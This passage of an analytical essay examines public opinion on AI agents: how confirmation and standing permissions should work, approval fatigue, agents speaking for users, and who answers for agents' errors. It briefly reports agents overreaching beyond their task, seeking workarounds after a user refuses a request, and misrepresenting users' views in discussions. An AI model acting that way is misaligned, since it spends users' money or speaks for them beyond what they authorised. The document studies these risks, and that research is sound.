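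Respondents to the American survey did not deliberate or hear from experts. They answered alone after reading a short description of each task with an AI-generated picture. They had all used AI before, and 61.9% had a positive attitude toward it, so Americans in general would probably want less automation than these averages suggest. The order of the nine areas may be more reliable than the averages, since enthusiasm for AI could raise the averages in every area. Finance looks less worrying here than it did at the forum, but it is hard to say why. Discussion may have made the forum's participants more cautious, but one of the forum's two countries was India, and the financial tasks may also have been different.

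### Whether AI could decide better than politicians

The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 38% of participants in the sixth Global Dialogues round agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. Some people who hold this view may still be unwilling to let an AI system pay a bill.

That figure has hardly moved. The project also reported 38% in its account of the fourth round, from May 2025, and 36.6% in that of the ninth. Its snapshot of trust said that agreement had risen slightly with each round between March and August 2025. With about 1,000 participants per round, chance alone could easily produce differences of a point or two.

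The exception is the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, which puts agreement at 58%. The project appears to have matched the wording of one question with the result of another. *How the World Lives with AI*, its report on the same year, gives both numbers in one paragraph: 58% trusted AI chatbots more than elected representatives, and 37% agreed, when asked directly, that AI could make better decisions for them.

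Even the claim that 58% trust chatbots *more* may distort an earlier result. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, Tech and Social Cohesion's article on the fourth round, reports that 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28% who trusted elected officials to do so. Someone who trusted both would be counted in the 58% even if they trusted elected officials more. The number seems to have changed meaning twice as the project's findings passed from one summary to the next. A separate question or an unusual round could also have produced the 58%, but the other reports mention neither, so 37 to 38% is the better figure.

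Agreeing with this statement is very different from handing over a task, because agreeing doesn't give an AI system any power. The statement also compares AI with politicians, who were among the least trusted groups in the sixth round, so some people may have been expressing a low opinion of their representatives more than a high opinion of AI. And voters have already delegated these decisions. Replacing a member of parliament with AI would change who makes them, but letting an agent take over a bank account would mean giving up decisions that the account holder makes herself.

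In its ninth round, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 participants in 69 countries how they would most like their community to handle decisions. Almost half (49.7%) wanted AI to help them understand the issues while they made the decision. Only 3.7% chose an AI system that decides on their behalf, and 8.4% chose another human deciding for them.

The project also asked participants to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6% said that it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. This suggests that fear of mistakes was not their only objection. One widely endorsed reason was that humans have to live with these decisions and so should make them.

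## Confirmation: when an agent must ask before it acts

The final approval that reassured participants in the Industry-Wide Forum is only one kind of control. For the woman in Lagos, control over an agent that books flights could mean at least five things:

- Consent once: when she sets up the agent, she agrees that it may act for her, and she connects her email and her card.
- Standing permission: she approves a whole class of later actions, such as any refundable booking under $200.
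- Confirmation: the agent shows her a particular flight and waits for her approval before paying.
- Notice afterwards: the agent pays for the flight and then tells her what it bought.
- The power to undo: she can cancel the ticket after the agent has bought it.

These controls differ mainly in what the user knows when she decides. At setup she doesn't know which flights the agent will find, but a confirmation request can show her the date and price. A notice after the purchase gives her a decision to make only if she can undo it, and the option to undo is little use if she doesn't know about the purchase.

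The three exercises covered different parts of this list, going by the organisers' summaries:

| | 2024 Meta forum | Industry-Wide Forum | Global Dialogues, sixth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent once | Yes, for memory | Not reported | Possibly (people wanted agents to "request consent") |
| Standing permission | For memory only, through settings | Not reported | Not reported |
| Confirmation | Not reported | Yes, as final approval | Yes, for money, medical actions and family logistics |
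| Notice afterwards | Yes, as transparency about completed tasks | Not reported | Not reported |
| The power to undo | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, as an easy way to undo mistakes |

The summaries leave out many of the proposals, so "not reported" doesn't mean that nobody asked. The gap still matters for standing permission, which is the main alternative to asking every time. None of the summaries covers whether people would accept it for bookings or payments.

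### How many people want the agent to ask

The Collective Intelligence Project reports that around eight in ten participants in the sixth Global Dialogues round preferred systems that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this made them slower. The project's examples were handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics. Its post doesn't give the question's wording or separate results for each setting, so participants may have been stricter about money than about family logistics. Requiring permission for a medical suggestion is also a little odd, since a suggestion changes nothing by itself, but some participants may have pictured an agent that goes on to order the medicine.

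*The Global Representativeness Index* (2026), which studies how closely the Global Dialogues samples match the world's population, counts 1,037 respondents in about 60 countries for this round. That is five more respondents than the project's appendix lists. Chance should have little effect on a majority this large, but it is less certain what people's answers mean.

Participants had to choose between permission and speed, and speed is fairly easy to give up. If the woman in Lagos gets her flight an hour later, she has probably lost nothing. The main burden of confirmation is that she has to stop, read the request and think about it. The Collective Intelligence Project similarly wrote, when it announced the round, that the level of oversight trades off with effort. Someone could prefer a slow agent that asks to a fast one that doesn't, and still not want to answer thirty questions about one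 trip. The result is good evidence that people want a say in high-stakes actions, but much weaker evidence about how often they would put up with being interrupted.

The Industry-Wide Forum's finding is more specific about timing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gives the example of requiring approval "before finalizing an action", which would let an agent search, compare and fill in forms on its own until it was ready to pay. Neither the lab nor Meta gives a percentage for this or the forum's other findings.

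Participants in the 2024 Meta forum made a milder demand. According to CDDRL, they were less comfortable with agents completing tasks autonomously if the agents weren't open about what they did. A message sent after the booking, such as "I booked your flight", could satisfy this. The summaries don't mention any proposal about confirmation, so it's unclear whether these participants would have been happy without it.

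*The Delegation Contract*, a commercial survey by Blackbox, covers 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Of these, 77% preferred human approval before an agent acts, but only 47% wanted to approve every financial transaction manually, so at least 30% wanted approval in general without insisting on it for every payment. Blackbox also found that 44% would confine agents to limited actions in apps they had chosen, a form of standing permission. Sumsub, which sells identity checks, commissioned the survey and benefits if consumers worry about agents, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

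EY asked about some cases where confirmation seems least necessary. Only 36% preferred AI to apply discounts automatically at checkout rather than assist them or make recommendations, and 34% preferred AI to contact customer service to fix a problem without their intervention. An automatic discount can hardly hurt anyone, so some people seem to want a say even when very little is at stake.

### What makes an action consequential

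Designers who want an agent to ask only before consequential actions need a way to identify those actions. Cost is the easiest test for a program to apply because purchases have a price, but it misses consequential actions that cost nothing, such as deleting ten years of family photographs. A single spending limit also won't suit every user, since $500 could be reasonable for one and several months' savings for another.

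Irreversibility is a better test for the photographs. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes sorting actions by reversibility and by impact, meaning the damage an action would do if it were wrong. Both matter because many irreversible actions are trivial. For example, the woman in Lagos can't unsend a message asking the hotel when breakfast starts, but sending it by mistake would do little harm.

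Reversibility also comes in degrees. A hotel may give a full refund until Tuesday, half on Wednesday and nothing after that. If a user can recover a payment only by sending emails for three weeks, the payment isn't really reversible from their point of view.

An agent will find it harder to judge the effects on other people. Moving a dinner in a shared calendar is free and takes a second to reverse, but the user's brother may already have cancelled something else to be there. An agent that checked only price and reversibility would miss this, which may be why the Collective Intelligence Project put family logistics in the same group as money and medicine.

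Another possible test for when an agent must ask is whether the action could change the agent's own permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientists in which agents can edit files freely within the user's project folders but must always ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because such a write could change those permissions. A shopping agent could do something similar by saving a new card or raising its spending limit. Neither step costs anything at the time, but both make it easier for the agent to spend money later without asking.

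### A trip in 30 actions

Suppose the agent plans the woman's trip to Nairobi in 30 actions. It runs 26 searches, adds an entry to her calendar, sends the hotel a message about her late arrival, makes a refundable $180 hotel booking and pays $600 for a non-refundable flight. The number of times it interrupts her depends on its rule for asking:

| Rule | Requests | What she has to approve |
|---|---|---|
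| Ask before every action | 30 | Everything, including each search |
| Ask before any change outside the agent | 4 | Calendar entry, message, hotel booking, flight |
| Ask before irreversible steps | 2 | Message, flight |
| Ask before spending more than $500 | 1 | Flight |

Nothing in the findings calls for 30 requests for confirmation. The searches don't change anything, and the final approval that the Industry-Wide Forum's participants favoured comes after them. A search can still reveal something private, such as an interest in a fertility clinic, but she could control that better through her data settings than by answering 26 questions.

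The rule that fits the results most closely is that the agent asks before it changes anything outside itself. The user would approve both payments, as around eight in ten people wanted when money was involved, and she would see the message before it was sent. The agent probably doesn't need to ask about the calendar entry if nobody shares the calendar with her, since she can delete the entry in a second.

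An agent that asks only before irreversible steps would check with her about the message, which hardly matters, but spend $180 on a refundable room without asking. This conflicts with the preference of the 47% in the Blackbox survey who wanted to approve every transaction. It also conflicts with the Global Dialogues result if "handling money" includes money she can get back. Still, there is a reasonable case for letting the agent book without asking, because it could secure the last cheap room while she is at work, and she could cancel that evening if she didn't like it.

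This only works if she hears about the booking before the refund deadline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for medium-risk actions, in which the agent notifies the user and gives them a brief window, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. The agent carries out and logs low-risk actions, and waits for approval before taking high-risk ones. Thirty seconds may be enough for someone watching the screen, but not for a woman on a bus with her phone in her bag. A window that lasted until the hotel's cancellation deadline would be much more useful to her.

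Watching the agent work wouldn't solve the problem either. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, points out that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, which users could find hard to follow. Unless designers build in a pause, even an attentive user may not see the payment until it has gone through.

The $500 rule fits the findings worst. It doesn't cover the hotel booking or the message, and the agent could make four separate payments of $400 without asking. A spending limit would need to apply to the whole trip.

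The 2024 forum's results do little to settle which of the four rules is best. Any of them could meet the participants' wish for transparency, but only if the agent reported all the actions it had taken without asking.

An agent can also reduce interruptions by grouping its requests. After finishing its searches, it could show her one screen with the flight, the hotel booking, the message and the calendar entry, and let her reject any of them. She would have as much control as with four separate requests but would be interrupted only once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which examines how existing agents obtain approval, describes a similar approach in which the user makes one decision about a plan instead of answering a request at each step.

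If the plan on that screen reads only "book a flight for Friday", she is agreeing before she knows the price, and her approval works more like a standing permission. Airline prices also change, so if the fare rose before the agent paid, it would have to ask her again.

### Whether people read what they approve

The main objection to confirmation is that people who get too many requests stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. If the woman in Lagos presses "approve" out of habit, asking her four times protects her no better than not asking. It could even leave her worse off, because the company could point out that she had agreed.

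Much of the evidence comes from programmers, whose agents edit files and run commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically. Some had turned on a "YOLO mode" that allows every action without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

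In 31 of the reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the request didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. These figures show that a formal approval step can exist without anyone really reviewing the action. They don't show how often automatic approval leads to trouble, because people who used it without a problem had nothing to report.

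Some programmers turn off a real agent's requests for approval, but this is weak evidence that people don't mean it when they tell researchers they want an agent to ask. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Someone who has to choose between hundreds of poor requests and none might choose none, yet still want to see one good request before a $600 payment.

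How programmers use real agents still shows that people have limited patience for approving things, even if they are willing to wait, which the Global Dialogues question missed. If a company took the eight-in-ten result as a reason to request approval constantly, its users could easily end up approving everything.

The fatigue problem also affects agents that learn when to ask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that if a user always approves web searches, the agent could start approving them automatically. That seems harmless for searches, but for payments it could turn a tired user's habit into a standing permission she never chose to give. Participants in the 2024 forum preferred active choices to defaults for memory, and the case for an active choice is stronger when the agent spends money.

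Sending people fewer requests may not be enough to make them careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested rules that people wrote in advance, telling the agent whether to go ahead, ask, or never act for each category of action. The study compared these rules with two other designs, including one with a "human in the loop", and counted how often agents overreached, meaning they took actions the task didn't require.

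People who wrote rules were asked about fewer overreaching actions but approved a larger share of them. The rules blocked less overreach than either of the other designs, although only the difference from the human-in-the-loop design remained reliable after statistical correction. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, users had approved 133, and 15 ran automatically.

Part of the higher approval rate could come from how people sorted the actions beforehand. Someone who strongly objected to an action could have chosen "never", so the people later asked about it were probably more inclined to allow it. But sorting alone wouldn't explain why the rules blocked less overreach overall. Perhaps people became less careful because they felt they had already thought the decisions through. Whatever the reason, the result casts doubt on the idea that standing permissions will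 make people more careful with the few requests that remain.

The rules were also sometimes too broad. Three categories contained both necessary and overreaching actions, so "allow" could permit something unwanted and "never" could block something useful. A permission to "spend money on travel" has the same problem, because it covers both the woman's flight and an expensive insurance policy she doesn't want.

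Improving the requests would probably help more than sending fewer. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the user can recover from an action, so that she doesn't have to treat all actions of one type as equally risky. The woman in Lagos could notice that she wanted the 16th if the request read "Pay $600 for Friday 9 October, no refund" instead of "Continue to checkout?", which gives her almost no information. The agent could add that it chose this flight because it was the cheapest that arrived before six, which would meet the Global Dialogues participants' wish for agents that explain their reasoning.

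### When current agents ask

The products in these studies of approval are mostly coding agents, which combine confirmation with standing permission in several ways. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has five settings, according to *A Two-Dimensional Framework*. By default it asks before doing anything dangerous, and in the most permissive setting it doesn't ask at all. Users can also write rules about which actions it may take, must ask about or must never take. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that Anthropic later added an "Auto Mode", partly to reduce approval fatigue.

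OpenAI's Codex relies more on where an action takes place. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* explains that Codex can work without asking inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where mistakes can't easily spread, and interrupts the user when an action would cross the boundary. Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI both let users approve an action once or give broader permission for the session or longer. Devin, another coding agent, asks the user to approve its plan and then the finished code change. Its approach is perhaps the closest to what the Industry-Wide Forum's participants wanted, because the user gets the final say without having to approve every step.

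These designs all offer some form of confirmation, but several also let the user turn much of it off. The reported findings only cover agents that ask for confirmation, so it is unclear whether the public would want the option to turn it off.

The sandbox approach is also less useful for booking a trip. An agent can try a code change in a sandbox and discard it if it fails, but it can't try out a real payment to an airline. In the trip to Nairobi, the calendar entry, the message, the hotel booking and the flight all affect something outside the sandbox, so the agent would still need to ask for approval four times. Some programmers face hundreds of requests in a session, so approval fatigue might be less severe for an occasional traveller. It could become a problem again if she used the agent for all her shopping and correspondence.

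In EY's survey, 11% of consumers said they already let AI automatically refill shopping carts and make purchases. This kind of standing permission suits a weekly grocery order, because the shopper knows roughly what will arrive and a wrong item usually costs little. These shoppers might still want an agent to ask when the stakes are high, as a large majority in the Global Dialogues did.

Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked. According to the study, agents are also designed to look for another way to proceed after a user denies a request. Suppose the woman in Lagos rejects the $600 flight because she has decided not to travel. An agent that assumes she objected to the price might find a $450 flight through Addis Ababa, and under the $500 rule it could buy that ticket without asking her again. To prevent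 this, the agent would have to treat her refusal as applying to any ticket until she gave it a new instruction.

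## Relationships: agents that befriend users or speak for them

The 2024 Meta forum covered both how an agent should treat its user, such as whether it should respond to her mood, and what it may do in her relationships with other people, such as helping her make up with a friend. A person could answer these two questions differently. The woman in Lagos might want a warm agent but not want it writing to her sister, or she might prefer a brisk, impersonal one that handles all her letters.

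### Agents that respond to emotions

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that participants favoured human-like agents that can respond to emotional cues, though Meta's summary omits this finding. If the woman types "My father is in hospital and I have to get to Nairobi tonight", a human-like agent could tell her it is sorry, skip the question about seats and show her only the flights leaving that evening.

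CDDRL adds that participants wanted an agent to tell users when it picks up on emotional cues and responds in "human-like" ways. That doesn't show how many people would have rejected human-like agents that gave no such notice.

Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots raised a simpler version of this issue. According to the trade publication Social Media Today, its participants were significantly concerned about chatbots playing a human-like role, especially if users don't know that they are talking to one. The 2024 participants also wanted to know whether an agent was reading their mood. The woman in Lagos knows that she is using an agent, but she may not realise that it is reading her mood. If it detects how desperate she is to fly, it could use this to save her time or to sell her an expensive ticket.

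It is hard to decide when to show the notice. A line in the settings would help her little when she is upset, but a label under every sympathetic reply could become as tiresome as the constant reminders that participants turned against in 2023.

Agreement that "people will feel less lonely with AI" fell over the course of the 2024 forum, CDDRL reports, while agreement that AI agents save companies time and help people become more creative rose. Social Media Today describes a similar pattern in 2023, when people saw more benefit in AI's efficiency than in its companionship.

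Wanting an agent that responds to emotions is consistent with doubting that it will relieve loneliness. A good receptionist notices that a patient is frightened and speaks gently to her, but the patient doesn't leave thinking she has made a friend.

### What the companion figures measure

The Global Dialogues asked more directly about companionship. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 54% of participants found AI companions acceptable for lonely people, 17% found AI romantic partners acceptable, and 11% would consider a romantic relationship with an AI themselves. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reports the last answer with the condition "should AI become advanced enough", so some of the 11% may not have wanted a relationship with any AI system that existed in 2025.

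The 54% is consistent with the forum's result on loneliness, because someone can believe that lonely people should be free to have an AI companion and still doubt that it would make them less lonely.

People's views of AI companions depended a lot on who would use them. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, only 12.6% thought that the risks of AI companionship for a lonely older person generally outweighed the benefits, and nearly a third thought it depended entirely on the individual. People were much more worried about children. In the Index, 87.4% feared emotional dependency and 73.1% supported actively discouraging attachment, even though 80.7% considered AI a valuable educational tool.

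The project also found large regional differences on AI's social impact on personal relationships, with agreement ranging from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. These figures probably come from very small groups, since the sample would include only about ten people from Central Asia if it followed world population.

None of these questions concerned agents that carry out tasks. The companion figures appear to come from the fourth round of the dialogues, in May 2025, three months before the round on agents. The 54% therefore doesn't show support for a booking agent that befriends its user. Someone could welcome a companion for a lonely widower but not want one in software that holds her card details, because her affection for it might make her less careful about its recommendations.

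Real products separate the two roles less neatly. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of people who use Replika (an app sold as a companion) or ChatGPT, found that participants formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. It raises the same concern about general-purpose systems that act as both companion and assistant. A person who would never sign up for a companion could gradually come to treat the assistant that books her flights as one.

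Competence alone may contribute to this. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked people what had given them the impression that an AI understood their emotions or seemed conscious, 38 participants endorsed the answer "By selecting what tasks I need". Agnew reports that 54.3% would find learning and adaptation over time at least somewhat convincing as a sign of consciousness, compared with 36.5% for statements of empathy. An agent could therefore come to seem human-like by remembering what its user needs and getting better at providing it, even if it never expressed sympathy. A notice that appeared only when the agent responded to an emotional cue would not appear in such cases.

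### Acting for someone and acting as someone

The 2024 forum's main finding about users' relationships with other people, reported by CDDRL, was that participants considered an agent's help more permissible when the other person knew about it. Many participants may still have opposed such help even then, and "help" could mean anything from giving advice to writing the messages.

The Collective Intelligence Project distinguishes between an agent that acts *for* someone and one that acts *as* them, which is useful for thinking about this finding. The project doesn't define the two, but the difference can depend on what the person dealing with the agent believes. If a hotel manager thinks that the woman wrote the messages herself, the agent is acting as her until he is told that he is corresponding with her agent, and from then on it is acting for her.

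This is separate from autonomy. The woman might approve every word of a message that its reader wrongly believes she wrote, or the agent might say that it is an agent and then write things she has never seen.

The distinction hardly matters for most bookings, because an airline doesn't care who typed in the passport number. It matters more in the following cases.

**Drafting an apology.** Suppose the woman decides to write to the old friend she quarrelled with. The agent drafts an apology, and she reads it, changes a line and sends it. She has confirmed the message, but her friend will assume that she found the words herself. This matters because an apology is partly a sign that somebody has thought about what they did. The agent can correct her spelling without weakening that sign, but if it works out what she should be sorry for, it has done the thinking her friend cares about. Adding "my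 agent helped me write this" would satisfy the forum's participants but might ruin the apology. She could avoid the problem by having the agent ask her questions, such as what she would do differently now, and then writing the message herself.

**Sending birthday greetings unseen.** Suppose she gives the agent standing permission to congratulate forty relatives, and it does so all year without showing her the messages. A spending limit wouldn't stop them. But her cousin believes she remembered his birthday, and she doesn't know what the agent told him. If he replies that his wife is ill, the agent can either answer as her, which makes the deception worse, or pass the reply to her, though she doesn't know she is in a conversation. A greeting signed by the agent would be honest, but he might not care much about receiving it, since most of the original greeting's value depended on his not knowing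 the agent wrote it. Reminding her on the morning of his birthday and leaving the greeting to her would suit the participants' wishes much better.

**Negotiating with a landlord.** People often send lawyers or brokers to bargain for them, so an agent can naturally do this for the woman. The landlord loses little by knowing that he is dealing with an agent, and he can ask whether its acceptance is final or she still has to approve the rent. She faces the greater risk, because the agent might accept an increase she would have refused or reveal that she could afford more. Final approval, which participants in the Industry-Wide Forum wanted for financial tasks, protects her against a bad agreement but doesn't stop the agent from revealing what she can afford. If the agent poses as her, the landlord may reasonably treat its offer as her promise.

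A man exchanging dating messages with a woman is trying to find out whether she is funny, kind or interested in him, and her messages are most of his evidence. If an agent writes them for her, it misleads him about what he wants to know. A single notice at the start wouldn't be enough, because he couldn't tell which of the later jokes were hers. Having the agent find an evening when they are both free is much less of a problem.

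People also seem to doubt that AI improves dating. Boston University's *Plenty of skepticism of AI in dating apps, especially among women* (2025) reports a survey in which more than twice as many people disagreed as agreed that AI in dating apps will lead to more successful relationships. The gap was larger among women. But the question covered AI in dating apps in general, including software that suggests partners, so the result is only weak evidence about agents that write messages.

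### What people thought of agents that spoke for them

Participants in the forums mostly had to imagine an agent speaking on their behalf. In two studies from 2026, agents spoke for people in group discussions about policy and other questions. In both, it was clear that agents were speaking, so the studies don't show how people react to an agent that poses as its user.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, recruited 746 Americans and asked them to divide a budget among four priorities in AI policy. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. Each participant went through three procedures in random order and then compared them:

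| Procedure | How the participant's views enter | Average satisfaction (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The participant takes part in a discussion with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Representative agent | An agent interviews the participant, then speaks for them in the discussion | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One AI model interviews the participant and writes the budget without a discussion | 6.1 |

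Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and hadn't said anything they wouldn't have said. They also rated having an agent speak for them about as fair as speaking for themselves. But they were more satisfied when they spoke for themselves, and their ratings of the agent's accuracy explained almost none of that difference.

Participants wanted more than accuracy. One complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another asked for human involvement beyond the beginning. Others were less keen on speaking for themselves because they found it hard to keep up with the AI agents. If many had this difficulty, direct discussion might have scored even higher with human partners. Participants split evenly when asked to compare a representative agent with a discussion among humans, which they hadn't tried in the study.

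Anthis and colleagues emphasise that representative agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. This figure seems to come from a separate satisfaction questionnaire, and on the ten-point scale in the table, the agents closed only about half the gap.

Participants who thought of their agent as more human-like were also more in favour of letting it represent them. This correlation may only reflect a general fondness for AI. But an agent's warm manner might also make its user more willing to let it speak for her, which is a reason to consider the forum's two questions together.

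### Inspecting and correcting what an agent said

The agents in that study had just interviewed their users about the topic. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, a public website where agents can join discussions that their users may not even know about. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It looks through the open discussions at intervals she chooses, joins those it judges its notes sufficient for, and writes an opinion on her behalf. It also ranks proposed group statements, and a voting rule combines the rankings to select one.

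The user can edit or withdraw the opinion at any time, or have the agent rewrite it. Every week, the site emails her about one thing her agent did that another AI model rated as especially likely to misrepresent her.

Hardly anyone used these powers. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had revised one. The opinions themselves give some reason to doubt that the rest were all satisfied.

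Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. The size of this gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from such interviews. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without an interview on the topic began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". The agents may have been expressing the AI model's usual view of the subject instead of their users' views.

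Many users probably never checked what their agents had written, just as people approve requests without reading them. Having agents ask users about the topic before speaking for them seems more promising than relying on users to check afterwards.

A user's corrections to the agent's notes could also come too late. The agent's later opinions could reflect the change, but its earlier ones on similar questions stayed the same unless she found and edited each of them. Private messages would be even harder to correct, since the woman in Lagos could withdraw an opinion from a website but not a birthday greeting her cousin had already read.

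### Whether an agent should hold to its user's opinion

An agent in a discussion will sometimes encounter a good argument against its user's view. If it never gives way, it may defend a position she would have abandoned, but if it gives way too easily, it isn't representing her.

Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues tended to favour firm agents. The researchers varied how cooperative the agents were, and people whose agents were less cooperative and pushed their preferences harder more strongly preferred being represented to speaking for themselves. One participant complained that the agent "was steamrolled".

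In nearly 6,000 discussions among agents representing simulated people, agents instructed to be less cooperative or to write longer messages also had more influence on the final budget. People might want their own agent to behave this way, but not everyone else's. In the human study, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that somebody could manipulate the system to gain undue influence.

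Still, people change their minds. Participants' own budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Some of this shift would probably occur whenever anyone divides a budget twice, but an agent that stuck to the interview could argue for something its user no longer believed.

Low and colleagues describe an earlier proposal that an agent should reach the same collective outcome as the person it represents would have reached. By this standard, the agent should give way only where that person would have. But she wasn't there, so nobody knows what would have persuaded her. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the AI model's own leanings during a debate, so an agent that appears to have been persuaded may only have drifted in this way.

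An agent negotiating with a landlord has an easier option because it can usually pause. If the landlord explains that repairs cost more than the woman assumed, the agent can tell her and ask whether she wants to raise her offer. Low and colleagues suggest similarly asking users who edit an opinion on their site whether the agent got it wrong or they have changed their minds. If the agent got it wrong, it may have made the same mistake in other discussions, whereas a change of mind doesn't make its earlier statements inaccurate.

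## Accountability: who answers when an agent errs

Suppose that on Wednesday 7 October the woman in Lagos asks for a flight on the 16th, and her agent pays $600 for a non-refundable ticket on the 9th. She could demand at least four things:

- Correction: the agent or the airline moves her to the flight on the 16th.
- Human help: a person who has the authority to fix the booking takes over from the agent.
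- Compensation: somebody returns the $600, or pays the difference if the right flight now costs $750.
- Responsibility: somebody has to answer for the error, by explaining it, bearing its cost or preventing the next one.

She may get one of these without the others. The airline might change the ticket as a favour, though it did nothing wrong. A company might put her through to a friendly employee who can't refund anything. Her bank could return the $600 without anyone finding out why the agent picked the wrong Friday.

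### What participants asked for

Of the three public exercises, only the sixth round of the Global Dialogues has published results on these demands. The Collective Intelligence Project reports them as follows:

| Demand | Result | Whose answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | People want agents that make it easy to undo mistakes | Participants in general; no percentage |
| Human help | 94% want a person to step in when AI makes an error | Only people who use AI for work every day |
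| Compensation | Three-quarters consider automatic refunds for AI-caused financial mistakes very important | Either daily work users or all participants |
| Responsibility | Most place primary accountability on the builders | Apparently all participants; no percentage |

The project's post doesn't give the wording of these questions or the full distribution of answers. It calls the expectation of human backup "nearly universal", but the 94% figure covers only daily work users, and the post doesn't give their number. Other participants may well have shared the expectation.

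It is also unclear which person these workers had in mind. Someone who uses AI to draft reports may want a colleague to catch its errors, or may expect to correct them herself, whereas a customer with a bad booking wants to reach a human at the company. The Blackbox survey of consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan is closer to the customer's situation, and 71% of its respondents rated a human-only channel for escalating problems as important. But this figure doesn't cover what the human should be able to do, and an employee who can only apologise would leave the error uncorrected.

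The three-quarters figure on refunds could describe either the daily work users or the whole sample, because the project mentions those users in the same sentence. As far as the post shows, participants didn't have to weigh refunds against their cost. A company that refunds every error might raise its fees to cover the cost, or refuse to let its agent make large payments. People who call refunds very important might still prefer a cheaper agent without them.

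An automatic refund would spare the woman having to prove whose fault the ticket was. But somebody would still have to decide whether the AI caused the mistake. If she had asked for the 9th and then changed her plans, she could claim that the agent had misread her. A company worried about such claims would probably want to see a record of her request, so the refund would no longer be entirely automatic.

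Nearly half of participants also said that AI should be subject to stricter rules than ordinary apps. Most wanted builders to be accountable, but a person can want that without wanting stricter rules. They may think that the rules for ordinary apps are strict enough and that companies should answer for errors under those rules.

### How the question affects who gets the blame

Blackbox found much less agreement about responsibility than the Global Dialogues did. Asked who should be responsible if an agent makes a financial mistake, 38% of Blackbox's respondents wanted all parties to share responsibility, 28% chose the company that built the AI, 20% the user and 14% the platform where the transaction happened.

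Part of the difference may come from Blackbox's option to say that responsibility should be shared. The Global Dialogues result concerns *primary* accountability, and someone who favors shared responsibility could still want the builder to bear most of it. But this can't explain the whole difference, because among the 62% of Blackbox's respondents who named a single party, about 45% named the builder and nearly a third named the user. The rest could come from the countries covered or from Blackbox's narrower question about financial mistakes.

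Experiments suggest that people's judgments also depend on who is included in the scenario. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged the human user less harshly when the chain of events included a developer. The drop was statistically significant when the AI had a medium level of agency and smaller when it had a low level. Their judgments of the AI hardly changed. They judged the developer about equally whether it had ignored the results of safety evaluations for profit or never carried out any. A survey that lists the developer as a possible answer may therefore lead people to blame users somewhat less than they would if it described only the error.

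People may also blame the AI itself. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes an earlier experiment based on publicised AI failures. When a failure involved a moral violation, participants attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. The study also distinguishes moral blame from financial responsibility. Someone might feel the agent did wrong, but it has no money to pay for the ticket. The study compares how jurors divide fault when the AI can receive a share and when it can't.

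The Collective Intelligence Project's post contrasts builders with users and regulators and doesn't mention the AI itself as a possible answer. If participants had to choose among those three, some who chose builders may have blamed the AI and picked the company closest to it. That would still be a reasonable choice, since the company can change the AI.

### Whether the Stanford forums asked about liability

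Neither Stanford forum appears to have asked participants who should pay for an agent's errors. Liability is absent from both CDDRL's overview of the 2024 forum's nineteen proposals and the Industry-Wide Forum findings that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta published. Both are short summaries, so they could have left out a question on liability.

The Global Dialogues participants had no briefing and heard from no experts, which leaves a significant gap in the evidence. Deliberation could easily change people's minds about liability, because the drawbacks of a generous rule aren't obvious at first. A participant who wants refunds for every error might reconsider after an expert explains how users could abuse them, or might want them even more after hearing how hard it is to prove that a program was at fault.

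### Trusting the chatbot but not the company

In the Collective Intelligence Project's index for 2025, 55% of people trusted AI chatbots, while about 34% trusted AI companies. The project infers that trust in the product "doesn't transfer to developers", and thinks this complicates accountability.

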